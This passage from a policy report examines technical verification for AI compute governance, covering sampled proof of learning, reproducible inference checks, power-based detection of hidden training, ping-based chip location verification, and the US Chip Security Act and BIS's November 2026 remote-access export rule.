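While Ansari assesses how mature each tool is, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask whether a set of tools would leave a gap. They argue that an agreement has to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules, keep newly made chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and find chips that are already hidden. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals into these three categories and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. For example, seven of the eight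 include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification features, and four include cryptographic proof of training.

They conclude that as dangerous training needs less compute, the ability to find hidden chips will fail first. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Even a modest gain in training efficiency could therefore bring a training run that needs 10,000 chips today below that threshold.

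The two taxonomies have different implications for hardware security. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control a monitored site by cutting its power, even if every chip-level mechanism failed. On this view, attestation and cryptography matter mainly because they let permitted work continue, which makes governments more willing to sign a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how many states would accept a treaty whose last resort is turning off their data centres. If very few would, Ansari's research-stage mechanisms are still needed.

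### Checking a sample of the work

An inspector can check a claim about training without taking away a copy of the model. In proof of learning, a method Ansari describes, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. The inspector picks one interval, repeats the training from the saved weights, and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy.

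As training proceeds, the developer can send the inspector a hash of each saved copy of the weights instead of the weights themselves. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it commits the developer to them, because a different set of weights would produce a different hash. Yonadav Shavit has proposed repeating the chosen stretches of training on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The inspector would learn whether the results matched, and the weights would never leave the cluster.

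The developer has to commit before it knows which stretches the inspector will choose. Otherwise, it could prepare those honestly and falsify the rest. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference, therefore draws its random choices only after every commitment is in. It also makes test requests look the same as ordinary ones, so the computer answering them can't behave well only during tests.

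Inspectors need to repeat little of the work. If 1% of segments are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen segments include no false ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, whether the developer recorded 100,000 segments or 100 million. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance.

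Someone also has to decide how much hidden computation can be ignored. 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run is 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times what AlphaFold 2 took to train. Machine learning specialists and experts on the particular threat would need to judge whether that much hidden computation is dangerous.

The calculation assumes that each check gives the right answer. If checks detect only half of the false segments they examine, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. If they wrongly reject 1% of honest segments, an honest developer will face about three accusations in every 300 checks. Ansari reports that proof-of-learning schemes are not yet provably secure, so nobody can reliably estimate these error rates when a developer is trying to cheat.

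A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without repeating the work or revealing the inputs. In principle it could cover a whole training run, but Shavit judged it too inefficient at that scale. Even for single answers from a language model, *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that one earlier approach takes minutes of computing per query. Cryptographers are working to make these proofs more efficient, but a policy analyst mostly needs to know that a proposal relying on them for frontier training is not yet practical.

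### Getting the same answer twice

Repeating a calculation is difficult because the same model can give slightly different numbers from one run to the next. Computers round after each step, so the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel and may group them differently depending on how many requests it is handling at once.

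These small differences give a cheating operator an excuse. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, so an honest provider's outputs should differ little from the checker's. The method can detect when a provider has secretly replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits. Given one honest output and one from the compressed model, it ranks the latter as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time, using at most 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the provider.

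Cankaya (2026) tried to remove the differences altogether in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. He found that inference on Nvidia chips is almost always exactly repeatable if the checker knows the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the work was split between chips, and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra whole number each time the model runs. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add their results in an unpredictable order.

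Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. On one part of a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check some Nvidia chips without owning one. Writing the program took detailed knowledge of how each chip generation groups its additions, which Cankaya drew partly from other researchers' measurements of the hardware. Few policy researchers could have written it, but it did not require designing a chip.

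The method has been shown only for inference. Training uses the unpredictable kind of addition more often, although developers can avoid it. Chips from other makers would need their own measurements.

Cankaya's cost estimate also shows why the work needs a statistician. He calculates that a verifier could recompute 3,200 sequences a day with a few dozen processors, and would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsified 0.1% of records. But the formula treats the sequences as independent, and they come from only 50 batches of 64. If an operator falsified whole batches, the verifier would have only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detection would be about 5%. Raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 batches and 60 times the computing.

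### Looking for work nobody declared

Checking samples of declared work can't reveal a job the operator never declared. To find undeclared jobs, researchers have turned to measuring electricity, since every operation uses some. An inspector can put a meter on the power cable, outside the chip, where the operator's software can't reach it.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work such a meter could rule out. Ruling it out is difficult because the energy an operation uses varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. Suppose a declared job contains 100 units of work, and each unit of honest work uses between 1 and 1.5 joules. The inspector has to accept any reading up to 150 joules. If the declared job used only 100 joules, the other 50 could have powered 50 units of hidden work at 1 joule each.

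These ranges come from measurements on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. The 1.16 figure is a cautious upper limit, but one tested schedule hid at least 0.41 times the chip's capacity. With the strictest additional conditions, such as letting the inspector re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

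Even at 0.059, the meter could miss about 3.7 × 10^25 operations a year in a data centre with 20,000 H100s, if that figure also applied there. This is more than the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. Total power use therefore works better as a supplement to other checks than as a limit on its own.

The pattern of a chip's activity over time is more useful than the total for distinguishing training from inference. Each training step involves computing a prediction, working backwards from the errors and updating the model's weights, whereas inference involves only the prediction. The speed of the update depends mostly on memory speed, so the chip draws less power during the update, producing a recognisable dip in power use.

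In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cable and took about 10 million readings a second. Both teams trained software on labelled examples of ML training and other work.

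Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but he gave his software no examples of training. It learned only what the declared work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart (2025) had suggested the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposing that operators show that their chips' activity matches an approved pattern.

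| Prototype | Test | Main result | Against disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on 9 models of Nvidia GPU | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% of other work wrongly flagged | 43% to 87% accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48% to 88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
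| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings on one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of 5-second recordings flagged; all 188 hidden episodes found |

None of the three methods measurably slows the chip. Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest because it needs no new equipment, but it relies on the chip's own readings, which an operator who controls the software could falsify. Guarding against such an operator would require tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't yet exist. A probe avoids this problem, but inspectors have to install it and protect it from interference.

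An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms when secret training is rare. Suppose a regulator uses Rahman and Tajdari's detector on 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are secret training runs. The detector would catch about 99 of them, since it detected 98.9% of training in their tests. It would also flag about 300 of the 9,900 innocent jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Engineers can't choose the threshold alone, because the choice also depends on how the burden of an investigation compares with the harm of a missed run.

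Gargiulo and Kulp found that the methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. That might deter a company in a hurry, but probably not a government that wants the model badly enough.

Kimpson's figures look the best of the three, but his test was easier in some ways. He used a single model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and he left out the disguise that had given the other two teams the most trouble. His false-alarm rate also comes mainly from idle time, with only 29 minutes of inference. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but the true rate could be as high as six an hour. Across 10,000 chips, even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

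The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector sounded an alarm almost continuously whenever the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice these false alarms. But when training contaminated the recording, the detector could miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector with work that they know to be training. They would need to understand the detector well to choose a useful test, because it can detect obvious training but miss training that is well hidden.

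He also ran two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. One mislabelled every recording of a model reading prompts as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Both studies used the same model of GPU, hosted by the same company, so the difference in results came from the workloads and how they were recorded. An official who read only that the detector was 97% accurate would have had no warning of these failures.

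A person with strong training in signals and statistics can evidently make progress on workload detection without having worked for a chip company. Kimpson works in a university mathematics and statistics department and did the study through the MATS programme, on a GPU that a specialist company had already fitted with sensors. Nobody has offered comparable evidence for the sealed enclosure or the off-switch, which would have to be manufactured and then attacked by experienced hardware security engineers before anyone could say how well they work.

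## Network measurement: verifying where chips are

Ping-based location verification uses the timing of a chip's signed replies to check which country the chip is in, and requires no probe or sealed enclosure at the site. It is the chip-level mechanism that has come closest to becoming US law.

Timing methods are much less precise than GPS. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, gives a precision of roughly 10 to 1,000 km for timing and 3 to 100 metres for GPS. But GPS signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Nearby phone masts and wifi routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres in a city, but attackers can manipulate those too. An export official usually needs to know only which country a chip is in, so Brass and Aarne prefer a rough location that is hard to fake.

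### From a ping to a region

A later guide with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to run such a system. The operator first sets up landmark servers, which are computers with confirmed locations and reliable clocks. It can rent them from cloud companies. The servers need to be densest in countries that legally import many AI chips and near the borders of restricted countries. They work best when connected directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, because some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay.

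The landmarks then calibrate themselves by pinging one another. Because the operator knows the distances between them, each landmark can estimate how delay relates to distance on the routes around it. The guide recommends a method by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, in which each landmark fits a curve showing the greatest distance to expect for any given delay. About 95% of the measured distances fall below the curve. Networks change, so the landmarks have to recalibrate regularly.

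Next, the chip proves its identity by remote attestation. Most AI chips can't run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor handles it. If that processor could copy the chip's secret key, a smuggler could leave the processor in Malaysia to answer for the chip and send the chip itself to China. So the key has to stay inside the AI chip, and the processor should only pass on replies that the chip has signed.

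The first landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near its claimed location. Each of them pings the chip, typically 20 times, and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can only delay replies, so the fastest one best reflects the distance.

Finally, each landmark uses its curve to convert the fastest reply time into a maximum distance, which becomes the radius of a circle on the map. The chip should be in the region where the circles overlap. About 5% of distances lie above a 95% curve, so some circles will be too small. With ten landmarks whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one circle excludes the chip is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Sheng's method tolerates a few bad circles, which also helps if an attacker has taken over some of the landmarks. The guide recommends repeating the test over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings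 persist.

### What a fast reply proves

The curves are statistical, but the speed of light sets a firm limit on how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. The chip is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight, and routers and the chip itself add delay.

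Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 26 milliseconds through fibre. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it isn't in Shenzhen. Routing the traffic through a proxy in Singapore doesn't help a smuggler, because the landmark's random number still has to travel to the chip in Shenzhen to be signed and then back.

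Adding delay doesn't help either. If the owner holds back a 10-millisecond reply for another 10 milliseconds, the landmark's limit grows from 1,500 km to 3,000 km. The slower reply means the chip could be farther away, but it isn't evidence that the chip is nearer. An honest owner who did this could no longer prove that the chip was in the right country, and officials could treat very slow replies as a failed test.

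This protection depends on software that treats each delay as setting a maximum distance. Some location programs instead use each delay to estimate the actual distance, then find the point that best fits all the landmarks. A cheater could mislead such a program by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others, which would move the apparent position away from the landmarks with the longer added delays.

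A faster connection is a more serious problem than added delay. Suppose ordinary traffic takes 10 milliseconds to travel to a city 600 km away and back. The calibrated curve would place any chip that replies in 10 milliseconds within 600 km. An owner with a private, uncongested fibre line could get a reply from 900 km away in about 9 milliseconds, so the chip would look much closer than it is. Brass and Aarne consider this a real weakness of the method against well-equipped opponents. The vacuum limit of 1,500 km would still hold, but it may be too loose to tell neighbouring countries apart.

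### How accurate the measurements are

The guide cites two studies with location errors of around 100 km. Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz reached this figure in Europe in 2022, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 computers. Sheng and colleagues reported similar precision in the United States in 2024 with 450 landmarks. Kohls and Diaz's figure is a median, so half of their errors were larger. An official deciding whether to accuse a company also needs to know how large the errors can get.

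Europe and the United States also have unusually good networks. The main smuggling routes pass through Southeast Asia, and in countries with weaker infrastructure an internet provider may send domestic traffic abroad and back. If messages between a landmark and a chip 50 km apart go through a city 1,000 km away in both directions, the reply takes at least 20 milliseconds in fibre. That delay would show only that the chip was within 2,000 km of the landmark. The guide acknowledges that accuracy needs testing in each permitted country.

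The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, defends the idea of verifying that a chip stays within a 50-mile (80 km) radius. That radius is smaller than the typical error in the published studies. A single landmark at the centre of the circle could prove this only if the chip replied over fibre within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time it took to sign the reply. This may be possible at some sites, but export control rarely needs that much precision.

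Researchers have also demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used landmarks on Google's cloud, so it needed neither a new chip nor specially built servers. The demonstration is good evidence that the method works when the chip's owner cooperates, but it doesn't show whether the method would work against an owner with a laboratory and a reason to cheat.

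### The skills it takes

Verifying where chips are mainly requires expertise in internet measurement. The work includes choosing where to put the landmarks, keeping the curves up to date and distinguishing a chip that has moved from a cable that has broken. Seven professors were interviewed for the guide, and at least four of them had co-written papers on locating machines or files by network delay. That suggests the network was seen as the hard part, although academics may have been chosen because chip companies were less willing to talk.

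Cryptographers have to design the signed exchange so that only the chip can answer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already use pings to check where they store data, but it is hard to know whether the replies are genuine. Firmware engineers then have to get the exchange onto chips that customers already own. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the communication hardware is already there, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. These engineers also affect the system's accuracy, because each extra millisecond between receiving a ping and returning the signature raises the upper limit on the chip's distance by 100 km in fibre.

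A policy analyst can learn the speed-of-light arithmetic in an hour and use it to reject the claim that a proxy would defeat the system. Predicting how well the system would work in Vietnam also requires measurements from Vietnamese networks and someone who can interpret them.

### Pings compared with inspections

Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Ansari, they had several dozen landmarks in mind. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates differ on the cost of each server as well as the number needed, since even 40 servers at $25,000 each would cost $1 million in a single year. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of 55 of the AI servers in the smaller criminal case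 of March 2026.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared pings with the alternatives in 2026. As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer a location from the surrounding network all failed on security, and some also failed on other criteria.

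The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. A summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends a ping system with a few physical inspections.

Pings can catch more smuggling than random inspections on the same budget. Suppose a country has 100 data centres and one of them has secretly sold its chips to China. For $250,000 a year, a regulator could rent ten landmarks at IAPS's price, or carry out ten inspections at an invented price of $25,000 each. Ten random inspections would have a 10% chance of including the data centre that sold its chips. The landmarks can test every connected chip in the country every day, so they would be less likely to catch the smuggler only if the smuggler could defeat them more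 than 90% of the time.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often smugglers would defeat the pings. Nobody has run such a system against real smugglers, so any figure for that rate is a judgement. Running 10 million scenarios helps show that the result holds under many combinations of assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions cover what smugglers would do. Feldgoise himself says pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling they would deter.

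Inspections are also hard to expand quickly. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls them effective but labour-intensive. It suggests that independent auditors could share the work with BIS, but there is no system for accrediting them yet.

### Chips that don't answer

A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a ping. A smuggler can avoid ever connecting a chip to the landmarks, so pings will rarely reveal a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. They are more useful for letting honest owners prove where their chips are, which leaves officials with fewer chips to look for. Brass and Aarne recommend a central register of chips and their owners, without which officials wouldn't know which chips were missing.

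That list will include innocent owners. Suppose smugglers have taken 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a register, and 3% of the rest are offline for repairs or storage. The landmarks would get no reply from 3,970 chips, and only about a quarter of those would be smuggled. Owners can shorten the list by reporting sales and retired machines, as the guide proposes. Officials can also start with buyers whose chips all stopped responding at once. Some secure data centres never connect to the internet, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund accepts on-site audits for those instead.

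### Borders and tampering

An error of 100 km hardly matters in Singapore, but it does in Taiwan, which is only about 130 km from mainland China at the narrowest point. Since signals can't travel faster than light in a vacuum, a landmark beside a data centre on that coast could rule out the mainland if it received a reply in less than 0.9 milliseconds. The guide suggests placing more landmarks near such borders, or adding authenticated satellite signals such as those from Europe's Galileo system. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss timing signals over satellite networks. Satellite methods need antennas at the site, so an inspection may be simpler for a handful of border sites.

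Physical tampering is harder to address. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, they can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which will answer every ping on time while the chip runs in China. The timing will then reflect the computer's location instead of the chip's. Ansari rates software-based timing as feasible in the near term and says that versions with strong tamper resistance still need research.

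Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It is much harder to establish whether it could distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, or still recognise one after years of heavy use. In the meantime, stealing keys may not be worthwhile for a smuggler with thousands of chips if each key takes days of laboratory work.

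### Trust and compliance

Chip companies worry that foreign customers won't trust hardware that reports to the United States. After Chinese officials questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, the company published a statement that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that ping-based verification doesn't need either one. It reveals a chip's approximate location but not the data the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that under the proposed law, companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

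These replies address concerns about surveillance better than concerns about security. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that a mandate would give hackers something new to attack. Any feature that lets a chip respond to outside servers adds code that could contain a flaw, and security engineers would need to examine the firmware to judge the risk. Customers may also reasonably expect that a government able to locate chips will later want to disable them.

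The burden on customers who already connect their machines to the internet is probably modest. They would have to install the update, open their firewalls to the landmarks and explain any failed tests. The burden on manufacturers depends on what the government asks for. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a software version could take as little as six months, while major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years.

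Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Pinging the chip would give the same result in both cases, so a government that cares about remote use also needs rules for cloud companies.

### How the feasibility dispute ended up in Congress

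Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location checks on exported AI chips. Its sponsors said the technology already existed. In July the Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

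Meanwhile, Nvidia was building something similar. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The software would be an optional update and would use the chips' confidential-computing features.

Three months later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed it and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The guide's references on locating machines by network delay go back to 2001, so "new" is hard to defend. Calling the method "untested" is fair if it means that nobody had tried it on a large number of AI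 chips whose owners wanted to cheat.

Foster, a physicist by training, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence by itself. The software Nvidia had already built is much better evidence that a basic version was feasible.

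Political pressure on Nvidia rose sharply in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, and returned 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Foster said the scandal had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, according to the news site Infobae.

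On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would require some customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, explains that the requirement applies outside the United States to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. BIS will be able to audit their records. More than 100,000 GPUs already use the software, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

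Fleet Intelligence may be less secure than the system in the guide. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article that relays reporting by *The Register*, describes the software as collecting each chip's temperature, power use and network delay, signing the data with the chip's certificate and sending it to Nvidia. When a trusted landmark times the reply, cheating is limited because the reply can't travel faster than light. But if the customer's own server measures the delay, a customer who altered the software might be able to report a false one. The requirement also doesn't cover the resellers and shell companies that appear in many smuggling cases.

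The bill leaves the choice of method open. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that is "feasible and appropriate" at the time the law takes effect. On-site audits or inventories would qualify. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, makes a sound practical objection that the text asks for "periodic" rather than random audits, which could give a company time to move incriminating equipment. In June, Huizenga submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that would have officials assess the possible mechanisms and their costs.

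By 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was in the annual defence package with minimal changes, alongside the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the final approval. Congress had not yet released or passed the package. She says the bill would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, although CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough. If the bill passes in that form, BIS will have to decide whether to require pings, and it will need people who can judge a company's claim that its cheaper alternative works just as well.

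## Cloud computing and distributed systems: access rules and training across sites

A chip can pass every location check in Malaysia while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. Export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad, and a cloud provider that rents out its chips sends none of these to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to take this view. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the BIS guidance that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

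In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Many companies assumed it didn't. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers.

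### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account and how many chip-hours it bills them for. Its network equipment records how much data enters and leaves, and its meters record how much power the machines draw. The provider usually doesn't know what a customer is computing, because customers encrypt their data and some rent whole machines and install their own software. Confidential computing can hide the computation even from the provider's engineers.

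A bill is still enough for a rough estimate of compute. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. If the job achieves 40% of the H100's dense 16-bit speed, the total is:

10,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

This is about three times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The 40% is an assumption, though, and the bill doesn't show whether the job ran the whole time. If the customer left the chips idle for a third of the period, the total would be about 2 × 10^25. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, the total could be about 6 × 10^25.

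An engineer with access to the power records could rule out long idle periods, but would probably have to ask the customer about the number format. The estimate is therefore good enough to distinguish a very large training run from a small experiment, but not to determine whether a run near a threshold is above or below it.

### Earlier attempts to regulate access

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for US cloud providers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer's job could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked.

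A compliance officer can check a passport or a company register without knowing anything about chips. The reporting duty was harder, because a provider would have had to estimate the size of the job and then judge the possible capabilities of a model it couldn't see.

BIS took a narrower step in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it warned that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. A seller who encounters a red flag must look into the deal before going ahead. The warning did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips for ordinary business.

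The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips through the cloud. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* describes the vote as a threat to Chinese companies' plans for computing abroad. But the bill had not become law by mid-November, when BIS issued a rule of its own. The AI Overwatch Act's provisions on remote access are also still pending.

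### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre that the sender knows will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts.

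Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' Total Processing Performance. BIS did not give the threshold as a number of chips, but National Law Review calculated that a data centre crosses it with 758 H100s or 223 of the newer B300s. The threshold is less than half of what a customer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed.

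The rule also combines the capacity of "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are sites with physical or digital connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A provider can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between two connected buildings.

Sellers count as knowing about a prohibited use if they are aware that it is highly probable, and they can't protect themselves by asking no questions. They must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Sellers who don't need a licence must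 also warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A data-centre operator that takes on restricted customers and crosses the threshold also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change as a transfer even though no chip has moved. Operators who already provided a "significant volume" of compute to restricted companies must have obtained a licence, not just applied for one, by 17 February 2027. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same threshold.

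BIS now requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, which include the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the parties to the sale.

### What the threshold allows

The new threshold limits how much capacity a company can use at once, but not how much work it can do over time. At 40% of their rated speed, 758 H100s running for a year perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 chip-hours for V3, so a Chinese company could train a similar model on 758 chips in about 153 days without reaching the new threshold.

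A short job can exceed the limit of 12,000,000 TPP while doing much less computation than a longer job that stays under it. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week uses 336,000 chip-hours, while one that rents 750 for a year uses almost 20 times as many, but only the first exceeds the limit. A limit on capacity makes sense if the main concern is how quickly a company can train a model, but a limit on total operations would be better if the concern is how capable the finished model will be.

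BIS has a second test, based on its reading of the October 2023 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that a chip is "for" a restricted company if that company uses more than 50% of a data centre's total compute. A company can meet one test without meeting the other. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s has only 9.5 million TPP but uses 60% of the site. One that rents 2,000 of 10,000 H100s has almost 32 million TPP but uses only 20% of the site.

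BIS says the 50% test has applied since 2023, and it has invited companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, since BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing the law needed changing. More engineering advice would not settle either dispute.

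The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. National Law Review points out that, by its terms, the rule therefore doesn't restrict a Chinese company that rents chips at an American site. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal dealt with the providers that run such sites.

### Counting shared chips

Much of the rule's effect depends on what counts as "access". Suppose an operator with 5,000 H100s lets its customers borrow idle chips. A Chinese customer normally uses 300 but could use 1,000 on a quiet night. If only normal use counts, the customer has access to 4.7 million TPP. If everything the customer could use counts, it has access to 15.8 million, and the operator needs a licence. An engineer can remove the doubt by capping the customer at 750 chips in the scheduling software, which decides which jobs run on which machines. Morrison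 Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider going further and serving restricted customers from separate equipment.

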